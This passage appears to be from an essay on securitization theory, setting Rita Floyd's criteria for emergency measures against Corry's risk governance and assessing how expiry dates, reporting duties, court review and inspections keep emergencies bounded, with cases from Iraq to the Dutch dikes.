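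In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, a chapter of her later book *The Duty to Secure*, she imagines a poor country with an outbreak of dengue fever. Once ordinary measures have failed to reduce infections, its government must take emergency ones, such as imposing curfews and sending soldiers to kill mosquitoes. If it has no army able to do this, it must ask for help. Nothing overrides this duty to its own people, but its duty to protect foreigners lapses if the effort would make its own country unreasonably insecure. Popular demand does not make the duty begin sooner. Even if 70 percent of a drought-stricken city wanted emergency measures, the government could keep using ordinary ones until they had failed.

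A government that wanted to attack a rival could exploit this theory by saying that diplomacy had failed and that it now had no choice. Criteria meant to restrain emergency claims might then make those claims respectable, much as Hurd thinks the ban on war gives legal authority to wars that governments call defensive. Paul Roe comes close to this objection in the debate among Floyd and colleagues, where he describes the theory as a way for securitization to be "rescued" from its badness. Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that leaders in a hurry would consider the criteria at all, and expects many to deny that they are securitizing anything.

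Floyd replies that there is often more time than leaders admit. A fortnight passed between Boris Johnson's first request that people with symptoms stay at home and the legal lockdown. She also argues that just war theory has given critics a shared language for holding leaders to account, even though leaders abuse it. She cites the Bush administration, which tried to link its doctrine of pre-emption to the UN Charter. This example supports both sides, because the administration felt obliged to give reasons but invaded Iraq even though many governments rejected them. Floyd's criteria are so demanding that, as she admits, possibly no real case has ever met them. Leaders would therefore find it hard to invoke them honestly, but can still claim to have met them when the evidence is secret.

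### Governing a risk

Olaf Corry proposed governing dangers such as climate change through long-term precaution. His *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly (such as an invading army), from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible (such as a low-lying coast).

The Netherlands governs flooding as a risk through routine institutions, so it has no emergency powers to give back. After a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953, a government commission recommended dikes for central Holland that could withstand a water level expected only once in 10,000 years, well above any in living memory. Regional water boards maintain the dikes and pay for the work with ordinary taxes, and parliament can change the standard.

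Risk logic does not always lead to peaceful measures, and governments often mix it with threat logic, as American texts on AI do. Roe points out that one argument for invading Iraq was the risk that its future weapons would reach terrorists whom nobody could yet identify. He contrasts this with Switzerland, which manages the risk of invasion without attacking anyone, by training a large reserve army that would make the country hard to occupy.

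One objection, which Corry also discusses, is that governing risks makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical dangers. Fiona de Londras, a law professor who took part in the debate with Floyd and colleagues, gives a supporting example. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every UN member to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. Later resolutions required states to collect data on airline passengers and set up biometric databases. Even UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, now produces teaching materials meant to prevent extremism. De Londras doubts that "emergency" is the right word, because the Council never meant most of these changes to be temporary. Floyd accepts that her own theory cannot judge them, because it covers only exceptional measures.

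The objection applies much more to counterterrorism than to dikes. Managing floods requires information about water and soil, whereas officials managing the risk of terrorism want to know where people go and whom they pay. Risk management is most likely to become intrusive when the hazard is something people might do. Corry's approach therefore needs its own limits on what information officials may collect and how long they may keep it.

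Another objection is that regulation is too slow for a fast-moving danger. The Boeing 737 MAX provides evidence for and against this. After one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model the next day and the United States did so on 13 March. Regulators used existing powers and didn't need to declare an emergency. But they had let the model keep flying after a similar crash killed 189 people off Indonesia less than five months earlier. Regulation can be quick if officials already have the power to stop an activity and are willing to use it, but no official has that power over another country's weapons laboratory.

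### Devices that keep an emergency bounded

An expiry date restrains a government most when someone else can refuse to extend the measure. MPs voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act, most of which ended in March 2022, after two years. Congress also set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed after the 2001 attacks, but it made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

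Expiry dates can also work at the Security Council, because any permanent member can veto an extension. In August 1990 the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date, so any permanent member could veto their removal. Most of them lasted until May 2003, after the invasion had overthrown Saddam Hussein. In May 2000 the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. It lapsed on schedule, though the peace agreement that the two countries signed in December 2000 made this much easier. An expiry date does not prevent governments from renewing a measure they want to keep, and de Londras notes that the Council has always renewed the limited mandates of its counterterrorism bodies. It also does not bind a state that acts alone.

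Reporting duties don't require a court, and states sometimes comply with them readily. According to de Londras, nearly every UN member reported on its progress under Resolution 1373 within a few months. But those reports described how states were carrying out new security measures, not how they were limiting them. States that use force in self-defence must also report to the Security Council, which seldom examines their claims closely. These reports still have some value as evidence. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice said that a missing report might suggest that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

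That case also shows the limits of court review between states. The United States stopped taking part before the court ruled on the merits, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. Review worked better for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets European governments froze in 2001 because he was on a UN list of suspected supporters of terrorism. In 2008 the European Union's highest court ruled that the EU had violated his right to be heard, and the following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. EU members normally obey their shared court, and the Council needed them to enforce its sanctions, but a government has no similar leverage over a rival that has bombed it.

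Outside verification is more promising between hostile states because it can test a claimed threat before anyone attacks. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, North Korea let an American team inspect the site in May 1999. The team found a largely empty tunnel complex that was unsuitable for the suspected reactor, and the United States kept to its 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea. The inspection settled only the question of that site, and the agreement collapsed a few years later in a dispute over uranium enrichment.

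Inspections did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Their reports helped other governments refuse to authorize the war, but the Bush administration treated the lack of finds as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons. By then a large invasion force was waiting in the Gulf. By contrast, an empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri in North Korea had satisfied the Americans. Inspectors cannot disprove a government's claim if the government will not say in advance what finding would satisfy it.
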